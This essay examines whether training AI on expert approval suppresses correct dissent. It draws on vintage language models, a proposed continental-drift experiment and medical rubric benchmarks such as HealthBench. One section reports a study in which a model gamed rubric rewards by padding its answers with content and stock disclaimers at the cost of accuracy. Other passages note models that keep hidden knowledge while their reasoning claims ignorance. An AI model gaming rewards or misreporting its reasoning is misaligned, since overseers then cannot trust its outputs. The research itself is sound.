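Washing hands in chlorine belongs in the first column of ratios. If it had a 2% chance of being right before weighing the evidence, it was worth trying even if the evidence leaned slightly against it. Withholding antiretroviral drugs belongs in the last column, because patients would have avoided some side effects if Duesberg was right and died if he was wrong. Withholding them would have required evidence favoring his view by thousands to one, but the evidence was against him.

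The same formula can make too many harmless remedies look worthwhile. If H leaves out the time and attention each one takes, a hospital could spend its whole day on remedies that are nearly all useless. B also has to be realistic, because a quack can justify any remedy by promising a large enough benefit.

Whether a developer should want an agent that sometimes dissents also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The fairly good judge endorses 80% of correct dissents and 10% of mistaken ones. If 2 dissents in 100 are right, the judge endorses on average 1.6 correct claims and 9.8 mistaken ones, so only about 14% of its endorsements are right. It does better than an agent that always sides with the experts only if missing a correct claim does more than about six times as much harm as endorsing a mistaken one.

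## Language models trained only on old text

The fairly good judge and its endorsement rates are invented. To measure such rates for a real AI system, researchers would have to show it past disputes without letting it use what people learned later. Vintage language models, which are trained only on old text, could make this possible, and several now exist. The largest was trained on text up to the end of 1930, when most American geologists still rejected continental drift.

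### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a current model to answer as if the year were 1926 would cost less than training one on old text. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on three models. Told to ignore everything after a given date, GPT-4o succeeded on 65% of factual questions about later events, but on only 50% of questions where later events affected the answer indirectly. Asking it to think step by step cut the second figure to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. The best overall prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, raised the two figures to 74% and 66%.

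A question about Wegener is an indirect case. A modern model can avoid mentioning plate tectonics and still rate the ancient glacial deposits as stronger evidence for continental drift than geologists did in 1926, because nearly all the text about them in its training data treats Wegener as right.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) studied forecasting questions whose outcomes were already in the models' training data. It reports that models told to ignore those outcomes kept an advantage, even when their written reasoning mentioned nothing after the cutoff.

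### talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The cutoff comes from US copyright law, under which works published through 1930 are in the public domain.

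The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better than talkie on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

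Some later knowledge got through the filters. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get through when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes, or when a library records the wrong date for a document.

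Training talkie to hold conversations introduced more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers to new prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles.

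For a test of expert approval, the judge's identity matters far more than the style. Claude was trained on text about plate tectonics, so its ratings could favour answers that agree with the theory, even though its task was to rate how well talkie followed instructions. Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude with their own vintage models as judges, to make the later training "era-appropriate" as well. That would be closer to using the experts of 1930 as raters than anything yet built, but still an approximation, because talkie was trained on newspapers and parlour guides as well as geology journals and might judge like an educated reader instead of a professor.

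Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models.

### Smaller models with earlier cutoffs

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other vintage models. The table gives the models' results on two sets of school science questions and on recall of historical events from before each model's cutoff. To score on recall, a model had to give the right year and add something correct about the event.

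| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. On the harder set, only talkie does clearly better than that. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 77.4% on the easier set and 51.6% on the harder one. Some of the difference comes from unfamiliar modern wording, but a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to weigh a dispute about the Earth's crust well.

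Luo and colleagues took more care than most to keep modern knowledge out of TypewriterLM's later training. The answers in that training could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The finished model still described the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that the library catalogue dated by their first issue. The same dating error could put 1960s volumes of a geology journal into a corpus meant to end in 1913.

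GPT-1900 is part of Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, which tests whether a model trained on physics from before 1900 can reach the ideas that followed. One version received extra training on old physics texts to prepare it for instruction training and then reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. According to the model card for this version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, so success by the base model would be hard to interpret. Failure by either version would also reveal little, because GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder science questions.

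In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a language model of the same name on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875, a period that includes Semmelweis's work. About 7% of the documents were medical. The model predicted unseen Victorian prose better than GPT-2, an older general model, with 45% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). When asked about computers, it described one as a "hypertrophied lung". It could not stand in for Klein or Braun, because they wrote in German and text up to 1875 includes Lister's antiseptic surgery. A fair test for January 1848 would need a corpus of German medical writing that ended in December 1847.

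Vintage models are better at recognising period writing than at producing it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, many of which ask for the view of a particular kind of writer, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The vintage model talkie did best when models had to assign probabilities to genuine and false answers. On questions that required filling in missing text, it chose correctly 39.5% of the time, against 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size. Vintage models did clearly worse than commercial ones at free writing. A developer who wants to use a vintage model as a judge should therefore measure the probability the model assigns to praise or dismissal of an answer, rather than ask it to write a review.

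### Inventing a theory and judging one

Most discussion of vintage models is about invention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for general intelligence by giving an AI system everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) dates the proposal to early 2026.

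A more detailed proposal, called the Einstein test, would have a committee choose a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one. The system would receive only knowledge from before the discovery, along with a description of the problems scientists then faced. It could request experiments, and a team of experts would supply the results of any that were feasible at the time. The system would pass if it produced a theory formally equivalent to the historical one. In a test on continental drift set in 1926, the experts could supply du Toit's comparison of rocks but not a magnetic map of the sea floor.

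Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that current models could pass. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes deduction, which derives consequences from premises, from induction, which finds patterns in many observations, and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because the only known observation that conflicted with Newton's theory was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein also could not have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. In Zahavy's account, he made an intuitive "jump" with the help of imagined physical experience. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions once it had the axioms, but could not make the jump without some model of the physical world.

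General relativity required abduction, but that does not show that language models cannot perform it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) leaves the question open and recommends testing it, either with historical cutoffs or in artificial worlds whose laws the researchers have hidden. The paper suggests that if AI systems rediscovered old theories but produced no comparable new ones, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. Zahavy's argument from scarce data also fits continental drift poorly, because Wegener had plenty of observations.

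An approval-trained agent could be useful in such a dispute without inventing anything, because Wegener had already proposed drift by 1926 and the agent only had to judge it. Judging is often easier than inventing, and Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models could usually recognise the weakness of their own answers about the past. A model that failed Hassabis's test might therefore still have judged Wegener's proposal fairly.

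But *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment that suggests models may seem better at judging past theories than they are. A model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of rival accounts and had to identify which one reinterpreted the subject. Two pairs were invented and three came from history, including the dispute over whether quasicrystals, solids with an orderly but non-repeating structure, were real or just ordinary crystals grown together. Over 60 trials, the model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% of the time when other labels replaced them, and chance was 50%. Relativity was the exception, at 100% under both conditions, because its best-known formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Continental drift would be just as hard to disguise, because a model trained on maps could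 recognise the matching coastlines. The experiment tested one fairly small model on spotting reinterpretations, not on deciding which account was true, so the result is a warning rather than a general finding about judgement.

A judge also needs a standard, which depends on the date. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes favouring theories that respect established scientific principles. This rule would have counted strongly against general relativity around 1900, when absolute time was an accepted principle, but would have favoured it once special relativity (1905) was accepted. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff therefore gives the system a large part of the answer. Likewise, a vintage model that had learned American geologists' standards from their textbooks could reject continental drift without being rewarded for doing so.

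### Backtesting research questions in astronomy

Researchers can also test foresight with a recent cutoff date, which lets them use modern models and plenty of text. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) did this for research on the atmospheres of distant planets. Several systems wrote research questions from papers published up to the end of 2020, and Mao left the questions unchanged after that. For each question, a program found the eight most similar papers from 2021 to 2026. A language model, GPT-4.1, read them and recorded whether they answered the question and, separately, whether its premise still held.

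Later papers answered two of the ten questions in a pilot and refuted the premise of one. Astronomers had reported far less water on the planet HD 209458 b than expected. The question asked whether the low figure was real or an artefact of the analysis, and three later studies indicated an artefact. People had reworded the question before it was frozen, because the first version assumed the low figure was correct. They already knew of the later research, which weakens the example.

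The larger study compared ways of producing questions, with 125 questions from each:

| Source of the questions | Later papers took up the question | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen papers, fixed wording | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting pairs of papers, fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicting pairs of papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

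In this study, the closest thing to correct dissent is a question whose premise later turns out to be false. GPT-4.1 on its own produced none, although its training data extended into 2024 and so included some of the later papers. It asked broad questions about topics the field was already working on, and only 5% of them named a specific object. The last two methods started with a simple program, not a language model, that searched for papers reporting opposite results about the same planet. A similar program in 1926 might have found the conflict Wegener had pointed out between claims of sunken continents and gravity surveys.

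The labels are unreliable. A non-expert connected with the system under test and a professional team separately labelled the same 90 questions. They agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17. Two of the newest language models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with the professional team, so checking one model against another would have made the labels look much more reliable than they were. Mao therefore trusts comparisons between methods under the same judge but not the absolute rates. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 was judged to have answered more questions when it worked from conflicting papers than when it worked alone, and this held under all three judges he tried.

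This is a problem for rating after results, which assumes that raters can tell what the results were. They can tell whether patients died or an ulcer came back, but they may not be able to interpret a scattered literature or an ambiguous measurement like that of Greenland's longitude. Mao has also frozen 200 questions to be scored in 2031 against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no present model can have read.

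### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have asked a vintage model to judge Wegener against his critics and then trained it on the approval of period judges. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closest, but it used astronomy from before Copernicus and involved no reward. De Bernardis trained a very small model, with 110 million parameters, on general text from which he had removed astronomy, and then on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*. The share of its answers explicitly stating that the Earth moves was 4.2% before training on the astronomy texts and 3.3% after, but almost everything it wrote was only partly coherent. He also trained a larger modern model on the old astronomy. It began to write about spheres and epicycles far more often, but among answers in that old style, the share that put the Earth at the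 centre changed little. An experiment on drift would therefore have to score the model's position separately from its style, because a model can begin to write like a 1920s geologist while its position stays the same.

The proposed design starts with talkie's base model, because the conversational version has already been trained on Claude's ratings. Researchers would first check whether later text had leaked into the training data by measuring the probability the model assigns to statements about sea-floor spreading and magnetic stripes. They would also check that the training data includes Wegener's book in English and the papers of the 1926 symposium.

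Before any reward training, researchers would measure the probability the model gives to four claims: that the continents have moved, that the forces Wegener proposed moved them, that Greenland drifts by metres a year, and that an expedition to compare rocks is worth the money. They would use many wordings, reverse the order of the options, and add and remove evidence. The probability of drift should rise when the prompt includes the glacial deposits and fall when it includes Jeffreys's objection. If it does not, the model's answer is not based on the arguments and means little. The weights for this half of the experiment are already public, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the base model, the conversational version and the modern twin.

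A second vintage model would act as the raters, prompted to respond as, for example, an American professor of geology in 1928. It should be trained on a different corpus from the first, because a model that rates its own answers can only strengthen its leanings. Researchers could validate it on book reviews from the 1920s by hiding each reviewer's verdict and testing whether the model predicts it. They should also check that it rates continental drift more favorably when prompted as a South African geologist than as an American one. Existing English corpora will represent Americans better than the German and Swiss geologists who took drift seriously. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a vintage model does not establish what people of its period believed, so its ratings must agree with surviving documents.

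**Training on approval.** One copy of the agent would be rewarded for answers that geologists approve of across all of geology, including continental drift. A second would be trained the same way but without questions about drift, to test whether learning to please geologists on other topics still changes its view of Wegener's theory. A third would be rewarded for correct answers to questions that science had settled by 1930.

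The formula from Slocum and colleagues predicts the size of the effect. Suppose the agent favours drift in 30% of its answers before training, and the judges prefer the pro-drift answer 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, the fully trained agent would favour drift in about one in 2.4 million answers. At β = 1, it would still favour drift in about 10% of answers. Training usually stops before reaching these values, so the measured fall would probably be smaller. Researchers could not detect one answer in millions by sampling, but they can calculate the probability of a given answer directly from the model's weights.

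The modern twin would make a useful control because its training text treats continental drift as fact. If training on ratings from 1920s judges made it deny drift in conversation, but it still chose the right answer on a multiple-choice test, the reward would have changed its statements more than its beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that pattern in a model trained to please shoppers.

Each of the four ratings would need its own version of the judge:

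- For immediate rating, it would see only the agent's conclusion.
- For considered rating, it would also read the evidence and the replies. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens at once, roughly 6,000 words, so it would have to work from a summary of Wegener's book, and whoever wrote the summary could tilt the result.
- For next-step rating, it would compare proposals, such as sending du Toit to South America or measuring Greenland again.
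- For rating after results, it would need later text. Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models from a group of economic historians, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, but even the latest is about twenty years too early for the magnetic stripes.

Continental drift alone would not be enough to draw a conclusion. The test also needs mistaken dissent from the same period, such as Percival Lowell's claim that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars, and more dissent that proved correct. In the 1920s, for example, the geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that a gigantic flood had carved the dry canyons of eastern Washington. Most of his colleagues rejected this for decades, but later evidence established it. With 25 claims of each kind, the standard error of each endorsement rate would be at most 10 percentage points.

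If the model already gave drift a probability of 2% before training on approval, the old text would be enough to explain its conformity, and changing the reward would not fix it. If training on approval lowered the probability from 30% to 2%, the reward would be responsible. With talkie at its present size, the most likely outcome may be that the answers vary too much with the wording of the question to support either conclusion. In that case, the larger model that Levine and colleagues have planned would be the first worth testing.

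## Medical AI rewarded for meeting criteria that physicians agree on

Developers of medical AI can ask living physicians what a good answer looks like, whereas researchers testing an agent on continental drift would have to simulate the geologists of the 1920s. Developers do this on a large scale. Physicians write criteria, a language model checks answers against them, and the resulting score can serve as a reward in training.

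### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a widely used set of such criteria, in May 2025. It was built with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which describes a later medical test.

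Each criterion carries positive points for something a good answer does, or negative points for something it should avoid. A grading model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a woman with diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

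| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

An answer scores the full 22 points if it meets the first four criteria and avoids the last two. An answer that ignores the needles and invents a test result, but does everything else well, gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, or 36%.

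The grading model compares the answer with the criterion but does not check the criterion against medical research. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its criteria have no formal link to the strength of the evidence and the physicians gave no clear reason for the weights they assigned. The GAPS benchmark generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to trace but ties the score more closely to official advice, which can be wrong, as it was on peanuts.

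### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. HealthBench's developers, using their own measure, reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. Their grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

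In 94% of the cases, only two physicians gave a judgment, so most disputes were ties. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmarks should keep every individual judgment. A developer could then tell a wrong answer from one that "agreed with the minority physician".

These figures measure how consistently physicians apply a criterion, not whether the criterion is true. In 1983, any two gastroenterologists could presumably have agreed on whether an answer attributed ulcers to stomach acid, even though the consensus behind that explanation was later overturned.

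HealthBench also has a Consensus subset of 3,671 conversations, which relies more heavily on agreement among physicians. It uses 34 criteria for important behaviours, such as sending a person with emergency symptoms to hospital. A criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of the physicians reviewing it agree that it belongs.

A majority rule removes most minority views. If a tenth of physicians would support an unorthodox criterion and three physicians chosen at random review it, the chance that at least two of them would support it is less than 3%.

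### Scores and successors

In HealthBench's original results, answers that physicians wrote without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 60%. Physicians who could edit answers from the April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The brevity of the physicians' own answers probably explains part of their low score, because 39% of the criteria concern completeness. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500.

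*HealthBench Professional* introduced a harder successor to HealthBench in 2026, built from tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT for work. Three or more physicians write each rubric and revise it over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the April launch scores. LLM Reference's and LLM Stats' pages, both titled *HealthBench Professional*, list later scores reported by the laboratories.

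| Who answered | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | April 2026 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 66.0 |

The last two scores may not be strictly comparable, because laboratories can adjust for answer length in different ways. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese benchmark that applies 30 criteria to each of 2,500 cases.

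Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object in *Position* that developers train and test medical AI on human opinions and texts such as clinical guidelines, not on data about how treatments turned out. They argue that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard for an AI system to exceed every human expert, or for anyone to notice if it did. Most of what physicians agree on is presumably right, so a high score is still good for most patients. But when researchers tested established practices, they overturned 13% to 40% of them, depending on the search, so some of today's criteria will probably turn out to be wrong.

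### Agreed criteria as training rewards

Researchers now use the same kind of criteria to reward small, openly available models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a hierarchy of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed it after reviewing about 4,000 questions people had asked a health assistant. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of those criteria that it meets.

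Zhang and colleagues used this reward to train three Qwen models on conversations from the HealthBench Consensus subset. Scores on the subset rose by 67% for the smallest model, 55% for the middle one and 40% for the largest, relative to each model's starting score. The subset supplied both the training conversations and the test, but the reward came from RubricsTree's own criteria.

They chose the Consensus subset because its criteria are unambiguous and raters agree on them, which gives a steadier target for training. This is sensible, since a model learns slowly from a noisy reward. But a steady reward can still be wrong. In 1983, raters would have agreed on the criterion "Stomach acid is the main cause of ulcers."

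Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, use "consensus" differently, to mean agreement among language models. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model groups the proposals by meaning and keeps a criterion only if all three models suggested it. The researchers wanted to depend less on any single model because every answer to a question is scored against the same criteria, even if those criteria are wrong.

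Two medical experts judged 99% of the resulting criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 6.3% on HealthBench's hardest questions. After training, it scored between 23.6% and 26.0% with criteria from a single model, 32.7% with consensus criteria, and 39.0% with the full method, which also changed the scoring.

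Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may share an error, and that requiring unanimity can discard useful criteria that only one or two models propose. Suppose, hypothetically, that each model independently proposes a standard criterion 90% of the time and an unorthodox one 20% of the time. All three would propose the standard one 73% of the time and the unorthodox one 0.8% of the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore make the standard criterion about 91 times as likely to be included as the unorthodox one, up from 4.5 times with a single model.

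The full method also gives each answer 1 point for every criterion it covers correctly, 0 for one it leaves out, and −1 for one it gets wrong. This discourages long answers that contain errors. But if a criterion is mistaken, a model scores higher by avoiding the subject than by giving the right answer.

In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score answers by how well they fit medical standards. They used it to raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench to 62.7%.

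Laboratories disclose much less about how they train their commercial models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure new models. It says the feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds", but not whether the rubrics also supply training rewards. Even if they aren't used as rewards, the rubrics could influence the product, since a company that measures every version against a rubric will tend to release the versions that score well.

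### Correcting a benchmark's training labels

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, December 2025) shows how mistakes in a benchmark pass into a model. It examines MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate 55 medical scores and measurements from patients' notes. To save labour, the benchmark's creators used older language models to produce the reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculations, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and ordinary programs did the arithmetic.

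Some of the results were impossible. In one case GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, giving a level no living person could have. In another, a program added a number twice and got 16 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness with a maximum of 15. Ye and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate the answers with web search and a code tool. At least 27% of the 1,047 original test answers looked wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

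They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On 887 test questions, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. Both were graded against Gemini's recalculated answers, which favored the second copy because it had trained on answers from the same source. Physicians checked 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either answer, and agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 and the original in 10. The recalculated answers were therefore better, but the difference of almost 9 points is partly due to using them for grading.

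The study shows that a model trained on wrong answers learns some of them. Those wrong answers came from machines, so the study does not show that training on physicians' agreement teaches falsehoods. An error that most physicians share would be harder to catch with this method, because the physicians called in to settle the dispute would confirm it.

Some of the disagreements arose because official advice had changed. Before 2023, US guidance for converting methadone doses to morphine equivalents used a multiplier of 12 for daily doses above 60 milligrams. It now uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 milligrams therefore converts to 960 milligrams of morphine under the old rule and 376 under the new one. A model trained on the old rule would be marked wrong under the new one. Labels from March 2020 on the spread of COVID-19 soon went out of date in the same way.

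### An ulcer rubric for 1983

An invented rubric shows how this kind of scoring might have treated dissent that was correct. The example is set in late 1983, after Warren and Marshall published their first letters about a stomach bacterium. A patient whose duodenal ulcer has come back for the third time asks what causes it and what to do. The rubric's weights roughly follow *WHBench*, which gives 6 points for the main clinical conclusion, 4 for following guidelines and 3 for handling new evidence well.

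There are three competing answers. The standard answer is that acid causes ulcers and that patients should take cimetidine, the acid-reducing drug of the time. The blunt dissenter blames a newly found bacterium and recommends antibiotics. The careful dissenter recommends cimetidine for now, but says the bacterium may contribute to ulcers and suggests a trial of antibiotics.

| Criterion | Points | Standard | Blunt dissent | Careful dissent |
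|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names acid as the main cause | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends cimetidine or a similar drug | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advises staying on it to prevent relapse | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks about aspirin and other drugs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says where the evidence is uncertain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Blames an unproven cause | −7 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
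| Recommends antibiotics for the ulcer | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total out of 33** | | **30 (91%)** | **−5 (−15%)** | **26 (79%)** |

The blunt dissenter was right about the cause but deserved to lose some points, because nobody yet knew which antibiotics would clear the infection or whether clearing it would prevent ulcers. The careful dissenter gave the best answer the evidence supported but still scored lower than the standard answer. If the grading model counted "may contribute" as blaming an unproven cause, the careful answer would drop to 19 points, or 58%.

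Training can magnify a gap as small as 4 points in 33. RubricsTree and ConRub-Med both use group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers, seven standard and one careful. The careful answer then has an adjusted reward of −2.47, and each standard answer has +0.35. The size of the gap cancels out, so the careful answer would get −2.47 even if it had scored only one point lower than the others.

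The physicians could have written a better rubric by replacing "names acid as the main cause" with "describes the evidence for each proposed cause" and adding 5 points for suggesting a study that could tell the causes apart. The careful answer would then score 38 out of 38 and the standard answer 23, or 61%. The added criterion is a next-step rating, so even gastroenterologists who doubted the bacterium could have accepted it.

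### Points for hedging, referral and asking for context

HealthBench's developers could reasonably reply to this example that many of the benchmark's criteria reward caution and good judgment and take no side on medical theories. In Inspect Evals' breakdown, 21% of the conversations test how a model responds to uncertainty, 12% whether it asks for missing information, and 10% whether it recognises an emergency. The 34 Consensus criteria mostly describe general behaviours of this kind. Training a model only to send people with chest pain to hospital and to ask which drugs they take would not make it more likely to reject a new theory of ulcers.

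This reply works well for the Consensus subset but less well for HealthBench's full rubrics, where 33% of the criteria concern accuracy and 39% concern completeness. Physicians write those criteria for particular cases, and many of the criteria depend on current medical beliefs.

Criteria that reward hedging also have a limitation, as the ulcer rubric shows. The standard answer can get the 3 points for uncertainty, and a perfect 33, by adding that doctors are still studying ulcers, without mentioning the bacterium. A vague hedge scores as high as a specific and useful doubt, with less risk of a penalty.

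Physicians also have to notice an uncertainty before they can reward a model for expressing it. In HealthBench, a panel of physicians decided which conversations involved real medical uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 13.4% of judgments when the only uncertainty was medical, 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, and 28% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Physicians therefore seem to agree well on how to handle the medical uncertainties they recognise. But doctors told Warren that "everybody knows the stomach is sterile", so a panel in 1980 would probably have marked that question as certain and offered no points for doubting it.

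Training on rubrics can also reward the appearance of caution. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate grader. Three leading AI models compared its answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

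Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding content much more than avoiding errors. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to criteria met by including something. A model can meet a safety criterion of this kind by adding a stock disclaimer. The judges in this experiment were AI models, and the researchers did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more points for hedging would improve judgment.

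### Written guidance on disagreeing with experts

Developers also give their models written principles, some of which directly address disagreement with authorities. Anthropic, in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, asks the model to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, tells models to express uncertainty and not to flatter users, which is less directly about experts.

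Anthropic's principle would favour the careful answer in the ulcer example, but a written principle doesn't show how a model behaves. If a company trained a model on both the principle and the 1983 rubric, the two would favour different answers about the cause of ulcers, and the result would depend on how much each counted in training. OpenAI lists six qualities for its health rubrics: accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness, appropriate caution and usefulness. A model that departed from a guideline for good reason could do well on all six, but only if the physicians applying the rubrics recognised the reason.

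Old disputes are a poor test of whether models follow such a principle, because current models' training data includes the outcomes. Researchers could instead invent a disease, a guideline and a set of trials, and vary how strongly the trials contradict the guideline. A model that follows the principle should become less confident in the guideline as the contradicting trials get larger and better, but should stay with it when the only evidence against it is an angry letter from one doctor. Staying with the guideline in that case matters just as much, since a model that drops official advice too easily would also have accepted Peter Duesberg's false claim that HIV does not cause AIDS.

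### Rewards from what happens to patients

Kaul and Khurshid propose training and testing medical AI on real treatment outcomes so that it relies less on opinion. They surveyed the training data of recent medical models and found that the large language models learn mainly from text, and in some cases from patients' notes and scans. Only much smaller models, which read sequences of events in health records instead of language, were trained on treatments and what happened to the patients afterwards.

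*EvidenceAgentBench* takes an intermediate approach, basing its rubrics on systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, rather than on one physician's view. Such a rubric would have started to reward the bacterial theory once several trials had reported results, probably some years before the official US statement of 1994. It would not have rewarded the theory in 1983, when there were no trials to review.

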